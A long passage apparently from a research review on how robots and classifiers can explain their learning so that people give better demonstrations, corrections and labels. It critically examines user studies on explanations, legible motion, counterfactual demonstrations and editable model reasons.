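Merker and colleagues tested this with 12 people, who guided a real robot arm under three conditions in varying orders. In one condition, the robot only asked for demonstrations. In another, it first performed the movement it currently rated best, so that people could look for the problem themselves. In the third, it named the feature it was uncertain about and asked people to focus on it. Before each condition, the researchers reminded participants of all four objectives: keep the mug upright, keep it close to the table, and keep it away from the laptop and from people.

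In each condition, the neglected feature was distance to the person in one task and distance to the laptop in the other. Participants gave three demonstrations per task, 216 in all. The learner combined these with a fixed set of initial demonstrations. The researchers then took the paths that the learned reward ranked highest and scored them by the true reward, on a scale where 1 is the difference between the worst and best available paths.

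| Condition | Change in reward | Workload (0–100) | Average demonstration | Preferred by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | −0.018 | 28.1 | 17.3 seconds | 2 people |
| Watching the robot first | −0.016 | 28.3 | 14.6 seconds | 5 people |
| Named feature | +0.021 | 25.6 | 16.6 seconds | 5 people |

The learned reward was significantly better when the robot named the feature than when participants watched the robot or got no guidance (p < 0.001 for both). The gain was small, about 2% of the range, but in the other two conditions the extra demonstrations made the learned reward slightly worse. Watching the robot helped no more than getting no guidance, and participants who had watched it often misidentified the neglected feature. Similarly, the proposal-only group in the scout game learned little about the scouts' weights from their routes.

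Workload did not differ significantly, although the researchers had expected explanations to reduce it. They suggest that guiding the arm takes the same physical effort whatever the person is thinking about. Participants' preferences were split. Some liked watching the robot because they could see a concrete path and correct it. One who preferred no guidance said that knowing what confused the robot made them think harder about how to convey the correction.

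The third condition also combined an explanation with an instruction. "I am uncertain how to handle distance to the laptop" reveals something about what the robot has learned, but "focusing on distance to the laptop" would direct people's attention even without that explanation. The study had no condition with only the instruction, so it can't separate their effects.

### How much of the gain came from the learner

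The table above compares learning rules as well as conditions, because the learner used separate β's for old and new demonstrations only when it had named a feature. Merker and colleagues therefore reran the comparison with the same rule in every condition. When the learner treated the explained demonstrations like any others, the change in reward was −0.017, almost the same as in the other two conditions. When it used separate β's in all three, the differences were no longer significant (p ≥ 0.183), though they still favoured the explanation.

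Much of the measured gain therefore came from the learner knowing what people had attended to. Merker and colleagues argue that the learner can assume this only when people hear the explanation, since otherwise they might be focusing on any of the four features. That's a fair defence, but a robot that has worked out which feature was neglected could also assume, without explaining anything, that the next demonstrations will address it. The second comparison suggests that this assumption would have recovered part of the benefit here. It would probably work less well outside the laboratory, because the researchers had told participants in advance to focus on whatever the robot didn't understand. With only 12 people, the explanation could well have helped in its own right even though the difference was not significant.

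The explanation changed people's demonstrations mainly on the features the robot didn't name. The average score for distance from the laptop was 0.380 when the robot named the laptop and 0.378 with no guidance. But on the unnamed features, participants became less consistent with one another. When the robot asked about distance to the person, for example, the spread between participants in laptop distance was 3.4 times what it was with no guidance. People seem to have been less careful about the objectives the robot hadn't mentioned. That makes their demonstrations worse as general examples of the task, which may be why they were no more useful than the others to a learner that treated all demonstrations alike.

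Participants also became less consistent on the named feature. Merker and colleagues point out that the sentence about the laptop has two reasonable readings. Some people took it as a request to demonstrate a safe working distance and kept the arm closer to the laptop than in the other conditions. Others kept the arm as far away as possible. The sentence identified the feature but not what the robot currently believed about it, so people couldn't tell which way the robot was wrong. Merker and colleagues suggest adding a visualisation of the intended behaviour.

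An earlier experiment by Losey and colleagues also shows that the way a learner interprets corrections can affect what it learns. They had 12 people push a robot arm carrying a cup, and the robot updated either one feature per push or all of them. When both the cup's angle and its height were wrong, updating one feature at a time produced a reward closer to the true one. When only the height was wrong, the robot using this method was less likely to unlearn the correct angle, but it learned the height less well. In both tasks it made fewer updates in the wrong direction, with no significant difference in how long or how hard people pushed. Participants knew which rule the robot was using, so some may have adjusted their pushes to suit it.

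The person can also supply the information about what matters. In *Masked IRL* (2025), people's demonstrations come with an instruction in words. A language model uses both to work out which parts of the scene are relevant, and the learner is trained to make its reward insensitive to the rest. This addresses the same ambiguity without the robot having to explain anything.

### When the assumption about attention is wrong

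In the user study, the explanation always named the right feature because the researchers had chosen the neglected feature themselves. A robot that relied on its own diagnosis would sometimes name the wrong one. If it asked about the cup's height when the real problem was the laptop, the person would concentrate on height and might neglect the laptop again. The robot would also give less weight to what it had learned about height from the first demonstrations, even though that evidence was sound.

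A correct explanation can also backfire if the person doesn't act on it. Someone who is tired or distracted may hear that the robot is unsure about the laptop and still pass it at varying distances. Because the learner has set a high β for the laptop, it will treat this variation as strong evidence that the person doesn't care. It reaches the same wrong conclusion as a standard learner, and is confident in it because of the explanation.

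Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved that small errors in the assumed model of a person can, in the worst case, produce arbitrarily large errors in the learned reward. They also identified reasonable conditions under which the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model. In simulations, *Human irrationality* (2021) compared a learner that knew how a person fell short of rationality with one that always assumed the standard choice model. Whether the learner had the right model mattered much more than which kind of irrationality the person had. These results support Merker and colleagues' use of separate β's when people do follow the explanation, and are a reason for caution when they may not.

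### Asking for a choice instead of a demonstration

In a follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the same team changed the form of the feedback. The robot showed two simulated paths, and the person picked the better one. The researchers varied whether the robot named the neglected feature before its questions and whether it started from an "informed prior". This prior keeps what the demonstrations showed about the well-covered features but discards what they implied about the neglected one. Twelve people tried all four combinations, answering ten questions for each of two tasks.

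Naming the feature and using the informed prior each significantly improved the learned reward, and doing both improved it most. This time the explanations also reduced workload, from about 25 to 17 on the same scale, and made the questions easier to answer. Preferences still didn't differ significantly.

The learner again changed along with the explanation. Without one, it assumes that people attend to every feature equally. With one, it sets β to zero for every feature it didn't name. This changes how it interprets people's answers. It also changes which questions it asks, because it expects to learn nothing from two paths that differ only in unnamed features. The effect of the explanation therefore combines changes in people's attention, in the interpretation of their answers and in the questions. The explanatory sentence may have caused most of the effect, but the study can't show this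 because it had no group that got the same questions and learning rule without the sentence.

Simulations also suggest that the benefit of naming a feature wears off. With one neglected feature, the learned reward improved for a few questions and then got worse. Answers about the laptop alone don't show how to balance it against everything else. The method also requires the squares of the weights to sum to at most 1, so a growing weight on the laptop eventually forces the others down. For example, four equally important features should each have a weight of 0.5. If repeated questions push the laptop's weight to 0.9, the other three can have only about 0.25 each, and the robot will spill the coffee while going far out of its way to avoid the laptop.

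Some participants had the same difficulty. One was unsure how much to prioritise the named feature over the others, and another preferred to balance the features themselves. Merker and colleagues propose widening the explanation to more features as the robot resolves its uncertainty about the first, but they haven't tested this with people.

The lower workload may not carry over to other kinds of teaching. In *EgoAsk* (Hu, Zuo and colleagues, 2026), 18 people taught a household robot about their belongings, either on their own initiative or by answering its questions. The robot's questions reduced the burden of keeping track of what it still needed to learn, but overall workload did not differ significantly.

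### Asking whether a feature matters at all

Merker and colleagues' participants knew that all four objectives mattered, so neither study tested whether an explanation helps distinguish neglecting an objective from not caring about it. Merker and colleagues suggest that a robot could name the feature it is unsure about and ask whether it matters before requesting demonstrations. Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues had already built a system around a similar question in *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation* (2023).

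In their example, a factory has trained a robot on ceramic and metal mugs, and it crashes when its new owner asks for a glass one. The owner sees a crash near a coffee table and has no way of knowing that the glass caused it. The system asks for one demonstration of the right behaviour. It then searches for the smallest change to the scene that would have made the robot act as the person did:

minimise the number of changed concepts, subject to |aₜ − aₜʰ| < ε at every step t

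where aₜ is the robot's action in the edited scene, aₜʰ is the person's action, and ε is a small tolerance. Here the answer might be a ceramic mug in the same place. The system shows the robot succeeding with the ceramic mug, which Peng and colleagues call a counterfactual demonstration, and asks whether the mug's material should matter. If the owner says no, the system copies their demonstration with every other material it knows and retrains the robot on the copies. If the owner considers the glass object a cup and not a mug, the material does matter and the system doesn't make the copies.

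Peng and colleagues first tested whether people could list the concepts relevant to a task without seeing counterfactuals. In a pilot with five people, none did better than chance. Two listed too many concepts because they weren't sure what would affect the robot. The other three listed too few because they didn't imagine how the scene could change. For instance, when told to put an object on the blue pan, they named the colour but not the shape, since the target in front of them was already a pan.

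The main study had 20 people and used three simulated settings, which were a simple navigation task, a maze with keys and doors, and a robot arm moving objects on a table. It collected 240 responses to 12 tasks. People were significantly more accurate at naming what had caused a failure when they saw a counterfactual demonstration (p < 0.001 in every setting). The improvement was largest for the robot arm, where objects could have any of 29 shapes and 81 colours. Peng and colleagues say they compared different groups, but their procedure has people judge each failure first without the counterfactual and then with it. If the same people did both, some of the improvement could come from judging the failure a second time.

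Robots retrained with the more accurate answers also performed better, but the researchers simulated this feedback rather than using each person's own. They took the share of correct answers in each setting, varied the right concept that often, and otherwise picked a concept at random. The counterfactuals came from a perfect demonstrator, not the participants. The result therefore shows how much accurate answers help the robot when the system starts from a good demonstration.

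The counterfactual gives people something more specific to respond to than Merker and colleagues' sentence does, and their answers need less interpretation. A person who answers "The material shouldn't matter" tells the robot which feature is at issue and what to do about it, whereas the robot would have to infer both from a new demonstration. However, the system needs a list of concepts that might matter and a way to edit each of them in the scene, which is much harder in a real kitchen than in a simulation.

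People still had to notice when the system's suggestion was wrong for their purposes. In some tasks, the researchers assigned a goal for which the changed concept mattered, such as going to the blue object. Participants correctly rejected the counterfactual 79% of the time. Mistakes in the remaining 21% would be serious, because the system could turn one good demonstration into dozens of misleading ones if someone on the robot-arm task wrongly agreed that colour was irrelevant.

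## Robots whose questions and movements reveal what they have learned

A robot's behaviour can serve as an explanation. Participants in Merker and colleagues' study often misread the robot's best movement, but that movement was not chosen to communicate anything to them. *Here's What I've Learned* (Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey, 2021) describes a robot arm that chooses its questions partly to show the person answering what it has learned. People found it much easier to tell what this robot had learned and when to stop teaching it than with a robot that chose questions only to gain information, but they rated the two robots' final behaviour about the same.

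### Choosing a question for both sides

In their example, a person teaches the arm to put away dishes. For each question, the arm shows two ways of doing it, and the person picks one or says they don't know. The robot is already confident about where to stack the dishes but unsure how high to carry them. With the usual method, it asks whichever question should yield the most information. It might show one low movement that stacks the dishes and one high movement that doesn't. The robot learns a lot about height from the answer, but the person sees the stacking vary too and concludes that the robot hasn't learned where the dishes go.

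Habibian and colleagues summarise what the robot has learned as z\* = (μ, σ). Here μ holds the average features of the paths the robot would choose under its current beliefs, and σ holds how much each feature varies across them. They assume that people expect a question to resemble what the robot has learned:

P(Q | z) ∝ exp(−‖(μ_Q, σ_Q) − z‖²)

where μ_Q and σ_Q are the average and spread of the features across the paths in question Q. Combining the last few questions gives b_H(z), the belief a person would form about the robot's learning. The robot then asks the question that maximises

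I(θ; q | Q) + λ·b_H(z\*)

The first term measures how much the robot expects the answer q to reveal about the person's preferences θ. The second term, weighted by λ, measures how strongly the person would believe the truth about what the robot has learned.

For example, suppose the robot has learned a stacking error of 0 with no spread, and a height of 0.5 with a spread of 0.3. A question that shows heights of 0.2 and 0.8, with correct stacking both times, matches this exactly and gets a relative likelihood of 1. If the path at height 0.8 misses the stack by 0.6, the average and the spread of the stacking error both become 0.3, and the likelihood falls to 0.84, or to 0.58 after three such questions. Both questions show the same two heights, but the second misleads the person about what the robot has learned about stacking.

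As the robot learns, each new answer adds less information, so the first term shrinks towards zero and the second dominates. Habibian and colleagues prove this for people whose preferences stay fixed and whose answers are consistent with them. Late questions therefore mostly show what the robot has learned.

In simulations, questions chosen only to inform the robot revealed no more about what it had learned than random questions did. When the robot chose questions only to reveal what it had learned, it learned about as slowly as when it asked at random. The combined rule did well at both informing the robot and revealing its learning. But the simulated people interpreted questions with the same model the robot used to choose them, so the simulations couldn't show whether real people interpret questions this way.

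### What people could tell from the questions

An online survey of 50 people suggests that a robot's questions can reveal what it has learned. After watching three revealing questions at a time, participants correctly judged which of three preferences the robot was unsure about (p < 0.001).

Ten other people then taught a real robot arm three tasks, answering eight questions per task from each of two robots. One robot asked only informative questions and the other used the combined rule. Participants found the combined robot's questions easier to answer, more revealing and better focused on the uncertain parts of the task (p < 0.01 for each). When each robot played back what it had learned, participants' ratings of the two did not differ significantly (p = 0.233).

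With ten people, the tie is weak evidence that the two robots learned equally well. It could also hide an improvement in the feedback, because the combined robot gave up some information to be clearer and so may have needed better answers to learn as much. Habibian and colleagues didn't measure how accurate the answers were, so the study doesn't show whether clarity improved them.

A follow-up with ten new people found more practical benefits. In one task, the researchers secretly prevented the robot from learning which cup to pick up. After twelve questions from the combined robot, participants recognised that it had learned the shelf and the position on it but not the cup, while after twelve from the informative robot they were unsure about all three. In the other task, participants could stop teaching and deploy the robot whenever they thought it was ready. The robot was typically ready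 after two to four questions. People deployed the combined robot after about six, but answered all twelve of the informative robot's questions without deploying it.

Knowing when to stop saves effort. A person who knows that the cup is the problem could also correct it directly, but this experiment gave them no way to do so. Choosing between two paths can't correct a mistake that both share. If the robot is confidently wrong about the shelf, for example, a revealing question shows two paths to the wrong shelf. The method makes such mistakes easier to see, but to correct them, people need another way to give feedback, such as a demonstration or a push. The follow-up also didn't test whether people would deploy a robot that looked ready but wasn't, because nothing limited the robot's learning in the deployment task.

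Some participants were unsure how to answer when one path got the height right and the other got the stacking right. Habibian and colleagues suspect that a robot can show several features in one question but should ask about only one of them. In a separate online survey of 50 people, questions that varied two features were about as good at showing what the robot had learned as questions that varied one (p = 0.66).

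### Movements that give away their goal

Researchers can also design how a robot moves while it works. Legible motion lets an observer work out the robot's goal early in the movement. It differs from predictable motion, the short, efficient path that someone who already knew the goal would expect.

One standard way to score legibility assumes that observers expect efficient paths. Partway through a movement, the probability they assign to a goal G is

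P(G | path so far) ∝ P(G) · exp(−C(path so far) − C(best path from here to G)) / exp(−C(best path from start to G))

where C is length. A goal becomes less likely the more of a detour the movement so far would be on the way to it. The legibility score averages the probability of the true goal over the whole movement, with more weight on the early part.

Suppose that a red hole and a blue hole are 20 cm apart, both 40 cm ahead of the gripper and equally far to either side. If the arm switches to the blue hole halfway along the straight path to the red one, its total path is 4.4 cm longer than going straight to blue. With length measured in units of 10 cm, the observer at that halfway point gives red a probability of 61%. If the arm instead swings out to the red side, so that it is 15 cm off centre halfway to the holes, the detour to blue grows to 15.8 cm and red's probability rises to 76%,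 but the path to red is 4.4 cm (11%) longer than the straight one.

In their experiment with a good and a poor robot arm, Wang and colleagues also tested whether legible motion helps people correct a robot. The arm placed coloured shapes into matching holes and moved legibly, predictably or illegibly. When it moved illegibly, it started towards holes it wasn't going to visit. In half of the failures it headed for a hole of the wrong colour, and in the other half it would have missed the holes altogether. Each of the six combinations of competence and motion had ten participants.

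Legibility had no significant effect on whether people corrected the right trials. People also did not correct legible robots measurably earlier, although legible motion is meant to show the goal early. On average, the poor robot had 4.4% of its path left when people first stepped in if it moved legibly, and 4.6% if it moved predictably.

The task may explain some of this. Legible motion can show early that the arm is heading for blue instead of red, but when the arm is going to land just beside the right hole, the early part of its path looks almost the same as a correct placement. Participants could also wait until the last moment and still save the trial, so an early warning was of little use to them.

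The study was also too small to rule out a useful benefit. Judging from how much participants varied, it would more likely than not have found no significant difference even if legible motion had halved the rate of missed corrections.

The study does report one effect of legible motion on the corrections themselves. With the poor robot, physical effort correlated weakly with the precision of a correction when the motion was predictable (0.18) and hardly at all when it was legible (0.01). Wang and colleagues recommend predictable motion for robots that fail often, partly for this reason. But the p-value was 0.0075, and the paper's adjustment for multiple testing would require about 0.0045 for the eleven comparisons it lists.

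### Competence and a conflict in the figures

Competence had much clearer effects than legibility. These are the published averages:

| | Poor robot (25% success) | Good robot (75% success) |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that people missed | 11.3% | 2.8% |
| Successes that people corrected | 2.0% | 9.8% |
| Failures among uncorrected trials | 4.1% | 7.1% |
| Path left at first correction, legible motion | 4.4% | 16.1% |
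| Path left at first correction, predictable motion | 4.6% | 14.2% |

Wang and colleagues had expected the opposite, that people would trust the good robot too much and the poor one too little. They attribute the reversal to the higher standards people set for a good robot. The published figures for missed corrections conflict with other numbers in the paper. The poor robot ran 1,920 trials, 1,440 of which would have failed. If people missed 11.3% of those failures and corrected 2.0% of the 480 successes, they made about 1,290 corrections, but the paper reports 1,411. The published rates also imply that failures made up about 26% of the trials people left uncorrected with the poor robot and about 1% with the good robot, but the paper reports 4.1% and 7.1%.

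The numbers roughly agree if the labels "poor" and "good" are swapped in the first and third rows of the table. People would then have missed 2.8% of the poor robot's failures and corrected about 1,410 of its trials, which almost exactly matches the count. They would have missed 11.3% of the good robot's failures, as Wang and colleagues originally predicted. This is an inference from the totals, and only the raw data could confirm it. Until then, the study is not good evidence that people miss more of a poor robot's mistakes.

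The result for unnecessary corrections fits the totals better. People made more of them with the good robot, regardless of which robot had more missed corrections. But the average of 9.8% has a standard deviation of 17 percentage points, so a few very cautious participants may account for much of it. The good robot also got earlier corrections, which fits the idea of higher standards. Here the statistical tests treat all 1,950 corrections as independent, although they came from only 60 people, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this may overstate the certainty.

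If the labels are reversed, high standards can't be the whole explanation. People would have been less accurate with the good robot, catching fewer of its failures and interrupting more of its successes. One possible reason is that they had less practice at recognising failures, since the good robot failed only 16 times in a session, while the poor one failed 48 times.

### When people step in

Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, used a larger dataset from the same task, with 3,585 corrections from 120 people. They trained a model to predict when a person would intervene from seven features of the robot's movement, including its legibility, and then removed the features one at a time. Removing either path efficiency or the measure of how directly the arm was heading for the goal made predictions worse. They do not report that removing legibility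 made a difference. This agrees with the earlier result, though the two datasets probably overlap.

The timing of a correction, combined with where the person first gripped the arm and which way they pushed, helped the learner identify the intended hole before the correction was complete. Timing stopped helping when the researchers included the corrections made latest in the movement, and it added nothing when the learner was also given the point where the person let go. Many participants waited until the end of the movement to correct the robot, so timing would often be of little use in this task.

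Perceived competence makes the timing of interventions harder to interpret. A learner might treat an early intervention as a sign of a serious error, but people also intervene early when they expect a lot of the robot and see a small deviation. The learner would need to estimate how competent the person thinks the robot is.

Legible motion may be more useful when people share control of the arm throughout. In *Legible Shared Autonomy*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) built a system for people with motor impairments who steer a robot arm with a joystick. The robot infers which object the user wants and helps move the arm towards it. If a tissue and a cup lie in nearly the same direction, an efficient movement doesn't show which one the robot has inferred. The user may keep steering after the robot has inferred the right object, or not notice a wrong inference until the arm is far off course.

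At each step, their robot estimates how likely a movement would be if the user wanted the inferred object, and if they wanted the alternative most easily confused with it. It favours movements that distinguish the two objects while still making progress. It also takes more control as it becomes more confident and gets closer to the object. If the user lets go of the joystick, it takes over completely.

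In tests with 20 people in simulation and 15 using a real arm, legible assistance significantly improved users' understanding of what the robot had inferred and reduced their steering effort. Users here can act on an early signal immediately by letting go, whereas Wang and colleagues' participants only had to intervene before the end. But less steering doesn't necessarily mean better correction, because someone who wrongly believes that the robot has understood will also let go, which lets the robot finish the movement.

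### How strong the wider evidence is

*A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* concludes that people can teach robots better when the robots convey what they have learned. Some of the work it cites supports this fairly directly. In one study, telling people when, where and how to give demonstrations made their teaching more focused and reduced their mental effort. But the review also cites experiments in which robots learned faster by choosing their questions carefully than by asking at random. Those gains may come from the choice of questions rather than from people understanding the robot better. In Habibian and colleagues' simulations, questions chosen to inform the robot sped up its learning but revealed no more about what it had learned than random questions did.

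The review team also ran an experiment in which twelve people taught a robot arm to assemble a chair by stopping it and showing it where to go. In the first condition, their only information was the robot's movements. In the second, a screen also showed them the points the robot planned to reach and where it was unsure. In the third, they got this extra information from an augmented-reality headset and a wristband that squeezed when the robot was uncertain.

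When the robot communicated through movement alone, people misread which chair leg it was working on 35% of the time and taught it about the wrong one. They never made this mistake when they had a screen or a headset and wristband. The robot also placed the legs more accurately after people taught it with the screen than with movement alone (p < 0.05), and even more accurately after they used the headset and wristband (p < 0.001).

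This experiment provides some of the most direct evidence that explaining a robot's plan improves corrections, because it measured both what people taught and how well the robot then performed. The comparison with movement alone may be flawed, because the review describes the robots with displays as averaging the predictions of several neural networks but mentions only one network for the robot without a display. If the robots did differ in this way, averaging could account for some of the improvement. Averaging can't explain the difference between the two displays, which conveyed the same information from the same kind of learner. People may have taught better with the headset because they could keep their eyes on the arm, though several preferred the screen because the headset was heavy and uncomfortable.

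*Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026), a more recent review, examines 20 studies of robot teaching chosen from the reference list of one earlier paper, so it is not a systematic survey. Dallas and colleagues found that people gave redundant demonstrations when they couldn't see what the robot had learned, and that people infer learning from visible behaviour even when none is taking place. In one study, a robot's gaze made it appear to be learning continuously, and people adapted their demonstrations to it although its internal model never changed.

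In another of the 20 studies, a robot that changed position between demonstrations performed better than one that stayed still, although neither learned anything until the session ended. The movement made the robot appear to be learning during the session, and people considered it more important to give it varied examples. Moving may also have made the examples more varied by changing where they started. A robot's behaviour can therefore improve teaching without giving people an accurate picture of what it has learned.

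Wang and colleagues' participants also had a false belief about the robot, because the researchers told them that the arm was learning from their corrections in real time. It followed a fixed plan and failed just as often at the end as at the beginning. People who corrected the poorly performing robot dozens of times without seeing it improve may have treated it differently from a robot that was learning.

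## Annotators who see and correct a classifier's reasons

People can work out something about a robot's goal by watching it move. A classifier's output reveals much less, because it is usually a single label. An annotator who finds an email in the "hockey" folder can tell whether it belongs there, but not whether the classifier based the label on the email's topic or only on its sender.

Correcting labels may never settle that question. In *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning* (2019), Teso and Kersting use a set of small coloured images whose labels fit two rules. In the positive images, the four corners share a colour and the three middle pixels of the top row are all different colours. In the negative images, neither is true. A model can therefore learn either rule and get every label right. Mahmud and colleagues' self-driving car had the same problem with pedestrians and dogs. But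 an annotator who sees which pixels the model relied on can tell which rule it has learned, and object if it is the wrong one.

### Right for the wrong reason

Teso and Kersting's system CAIPI implements an approach they call explanatory interactive learning. The model picks an unlabelled example, usually one it classifies with low confidence, and shows the annotator its prediction along with the words or image regions that contributed most. If the prediction is wrong, the annotator supplies the right label. If the prediction is right but some of the reasons are wrong, the annotator marks the features that shouldn't have counted. CAIPI then makes copies of the example, called counterexamples, in which a marked feature has a different value but the label stays the same. The model trains on these copies along with the original.

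In an invented example, an email classifier adds up word weights and files a message under hockey if the total exceeds 1. Most of the hockey emails in its training data came from Bob, so "Bob" has a weight of 1.2 and "puck" only 0.4. A message from Bob about a puck scores 1.6 and is filed correctly. If the annotator only confirms the label, the training data gains another hockey email from Bob, and the wrong association gets stronger. If the annotator marks "Bob" as irrelevant, CAIPI might add three copies of the message, with the sender changed to Alice, Priya and Tom, all labelled as hockey. The current model scores each copy 0.4 and misfiles it. To classify the copies correctly, the model has to rely more on "puck", and the sender becomes less useful for predicting the label.

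Teso and Kersting explain why this works for a linear classifier that keeps its training examples at least a fixed margin away from the boundary between the two labels. If two copies, x₁ and x₂, both lie exactly on the margin, they have the same score:

w·φ(x₁) = w·φ(x₂), so w·(φ(x₁) − φ(x₂)) = 0

where w holds the weights and φ(x) the features of an example. The two copies differ only in the marked feature, so the classifier must be ignoring that difference. Copies that lie further from the boundary don't impose this condition, which is why the method only approximates a ban on the feature.

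The reasons CAIPI shows are approximate. It gets them from LIME, which varies the example, records how the model's prediction changes, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. Because LIME samples the variants at random, it can give different explanations for the same prediction, so Teso and Kersting ran it ten times and kept the features it listed most often. Marking a word that LIME lists but the model doesn't use does little harm, but if LIME leaves out a word the model relies on, the annotator can't tell that it needs correcting.

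One experiment used 70,000 pictures of clothing, each with a small grey patch in one corner. In the training pictures, the shade of the patch indicated the right label, but in the test pictures it was random. A neural network got 97.8% of the training pictures right but only 48.2% of the test pictures. Adding one counterexample per training picture raised its test accuracy to 82.1%, and adding five raised it to 85.8%.

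Teso and Kersting simulated those corrections with an annotator who marked the patch in every training picture and never made a mistake, so the result shows what the counterexamples can do when the corrections are perfect. They acknowledge that real corrections may be incomplete or noisy and suggest giving the counterexamples less weight. If an annotator wrongly marked "puck" as irrelevant, the method would generate hockey emails that don't mention pucks, which would teach the model to ignore its best clue. The effect of corrections also depends on the type of model. On the coloured images, they had little effect on a standard linear classifier but clearly steered one that favours rules with few features.

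In the study with real people, Teso and Kersting instead tested whether explanations help people judge if a model has learned the right rule. They told 17 students the rule and showed them three recorded training sessions with identical pictures, predictions and labels. In the session without explanations, 35% of the students believed that the model had learned the rule. The share was 65% when the explanations eventually matched the rule and 12% when they never did. So people can recognise that a model is right for the wrong reason, at least when they know the right reason, as these students did.

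The classifier's reasons are often bad early in training. Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, an earlier version of the paper, warned that such reasons can draw people's attention to irrelevant parts of an example, and suggested showing explanations only after the model has had some training. But annotators have the most to correct before then.

### A mail program with editable reasons

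The main user study in favour of showing reasons is by Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015), in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*. They tested EluciDebug, the email program that shows users the words behind its decisions, on messages about hockey and baseball. The program also showed how the number of messages in each folder affected a prediction. Users could add words, remove them, or drag a bar to change a word's importance. The program started with ten words and ten labelled messages, and another 1,185 messages were unsorted.

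The 77 participants had taken at most an introductory programming course. They had 30 minutes to make the program's predictions as accurate as possible. Forty used the full version, and 37 used a version that had no explanations and only let them label messages.

| | Labels only | Explanations and word edits |
|---|---|---|
| Messages labelled | 182 | 47 |
| Words added, removed or adjusted | 0 | 61 |
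| F1 score of the classifier people used | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| F1 score when retrained on all words | 0.94 | 0.87 |

The F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1, combines the share of messages in a folder that belong there with the share of messages belonging there that the program found. The classifiers of the group with explanations scored 0.08 higher, and each action improved them about twice as much, by 0.34 percentage points instead of 0.16. People in this group also scored 52% higher on a test of how well they understood the way the program made its predictions, and they didn't report a heavier workload.

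The last row of the table complicates this. EluciDebug used only a few words, to keep its explanations readable. A classifier that doesn't have to explain itself doesn't need that limit, so Kulesza and colleagues also trained classifiers on every word in the messages each participant had labelled, ignoring the word edits. The group that only labelled messages then did better, at 0.94 to 0.87, because it had provided almost four times as many labels. Even so, the other group's 0.87 was slightly above the 0.85 it had averaged with its edits. On this task, people who spent half an hour editing words would have got at least as good a classifier from their labels alone, if the program had used all the words.

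The editing tools also seem to have discouraged people from labelling. Three participants with the full version labelled no messages, while everyone in the other group labelled at least 56, more than the average for the full version. This is a drawback when messages are plentiful and easy to label. But editing words may be the only way to make quick progress when messages are scarce, as in a new project with only a handful of emails, which is the case Kulesza and colleagues had in mind.

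There is some evidence that the labels themselves were better. After the same number of actions, classifiers trained on all words were at least as good in the group with explanations, even though some of that group's actions were word edits, which these classifiers ignored. People who could see what the program had already learned may have chosen more useful messages to label. But the two versions differed in both the explanations and the editing tools, so the study can't show which was responsible.

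### Reasons with and without a way to respond

Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *No Explainability without Accountability*, varied explanations and feedback separately. They used the same kind of hockey and baseball emails and recruited 180 people online. Half saw the three words that had most influenced each prediction, and half saw only the prediction. Within each half, a third could only look, a third could confirm or correct the label, and a third could name three words that the model should have used. Everyone reviewed 20 emails, five of which the model had got wrong. The researchers didn't apply the feedback until after the session, so nobody saw the model improve.

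Label corrections raised the model's accuracy from 76.5% to 83.6%, and suggested words raised it to 86.2%. Explanations didn't improve this feedback, since the gains with and without them differed by less than 0.2 percentage points. This suggests that much of EluciDebug's advantage came from the ability to edit words, though the explanations here were only three highlighted words, much less detailed than EluciDebug's.

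The task was also too easy for explanations to help much. When the researchers asked participants which sport each email was about, 91% of the answers were right, 8% were "not sure" and 1% were wrong. People who make so few mistakes don't need an explanation to find the model's errors, and are unlikely to abandon a correct answer because of one. Seeing the model's words had a little more effect on which words participants suggested. Of the suggestions from people who saw them, 28% matched the model's top three, compared with 21% from people who didn't.

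With this inaccurate model, explanations increased frustration and reduced trust, while being able to give feedback did the opposite. In their comments, participants mostly blamed the model's poor quality, which the highlighted words had made obvious. Smith-Renner and colleagues had expected the frustration to come from seeing mistakes and being unable to fix them. In a second experiment with 180 people and a model that was 94.4% accurate, explanations had no significant effect on frustration. Trust depended on how explanations and feedback were combined. People who had to suggest words without seeing the model's words trusted the model less than people who got neither explanations nor a way to give feedback.

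Many participants also misunderstood how the model learns. After the first experiment, the researchers showed them an email that the model had misfiled and asked how the model would classify it now. Of the 60 people who had given no feedback, 53% thought the model would get it right. Some believed that such programs simply improve with use, and people who believe this have less reason to correct a model.

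### Guessing incomes

In all these studies with real people, participants could easily judge the answers for themselves. Nearly everyone can tell hockey from baseball, and Teso and Kersting's students knew the rule. Ghai and colleagues chose a harder task. Their participants judged from census profiles, which gave a person's age, education, occupation and so on, whether that person earned more than $80,000 a year.

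Of the 36 people in the analysis, 12 saw only the profiles, 12 also saw the model's prediction, and 12 saw the prediction with its reasons. The reasons appeared as a bar chart of the five features that affected the prediction most. Another bar showed the "base chance", which pointed towards the lower income because most people earn less than $80,000. The model was a simple weighted sum, and the bars came directly from its weights, so the explanations were faithful to the model.

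Each person taught two models, answering 20 questions for each. The early model had been trained on only two labelled profiles and started at 50–55% accuracy. The late model had already been trained on 200 correct answers. The questions were about the profiles each model classified with the least confidence, which are also hard for people. Participants had practised on 20 profiles, with the right answers revealed afterwards, and could consult income statistics throughout. Even so, their labels for the early model were only about 65% accurate. One of the researchers, who knew the data well, scored 75%.

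| Model | What people saw | Agreed with the model | Labels that were right | Errors repeated minus errors avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Profile only | 55.0% | 66.7% | −11.7 |
| Early | Prediction | 58.3% | 62.1% | −3.8 |
| Early | Prediction and reasons | 62.9% | 63.3% | −0.4 |
| Late | Profile only | 47.9% | 54.2% | −6.3 |
| Late | Prediction | 55.8% | 58.8% | −3.0 |
| Late | Prediction and reasons | 60.0% | 55.0% | +5.0 |

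The last column is the rate at which people agreed with the model minus the rate at which their labels were right. Both rates include the right answers people kept, so the difference is the number of errors they repeated minus the number they avoided, per 100 profiles. With the late model, people who saw only the prediction avoided slightly more errors than they repeated, while those who also saw the reasons repeated more than they avoided. The balance moves in the same direction at every step in both halves of the table.

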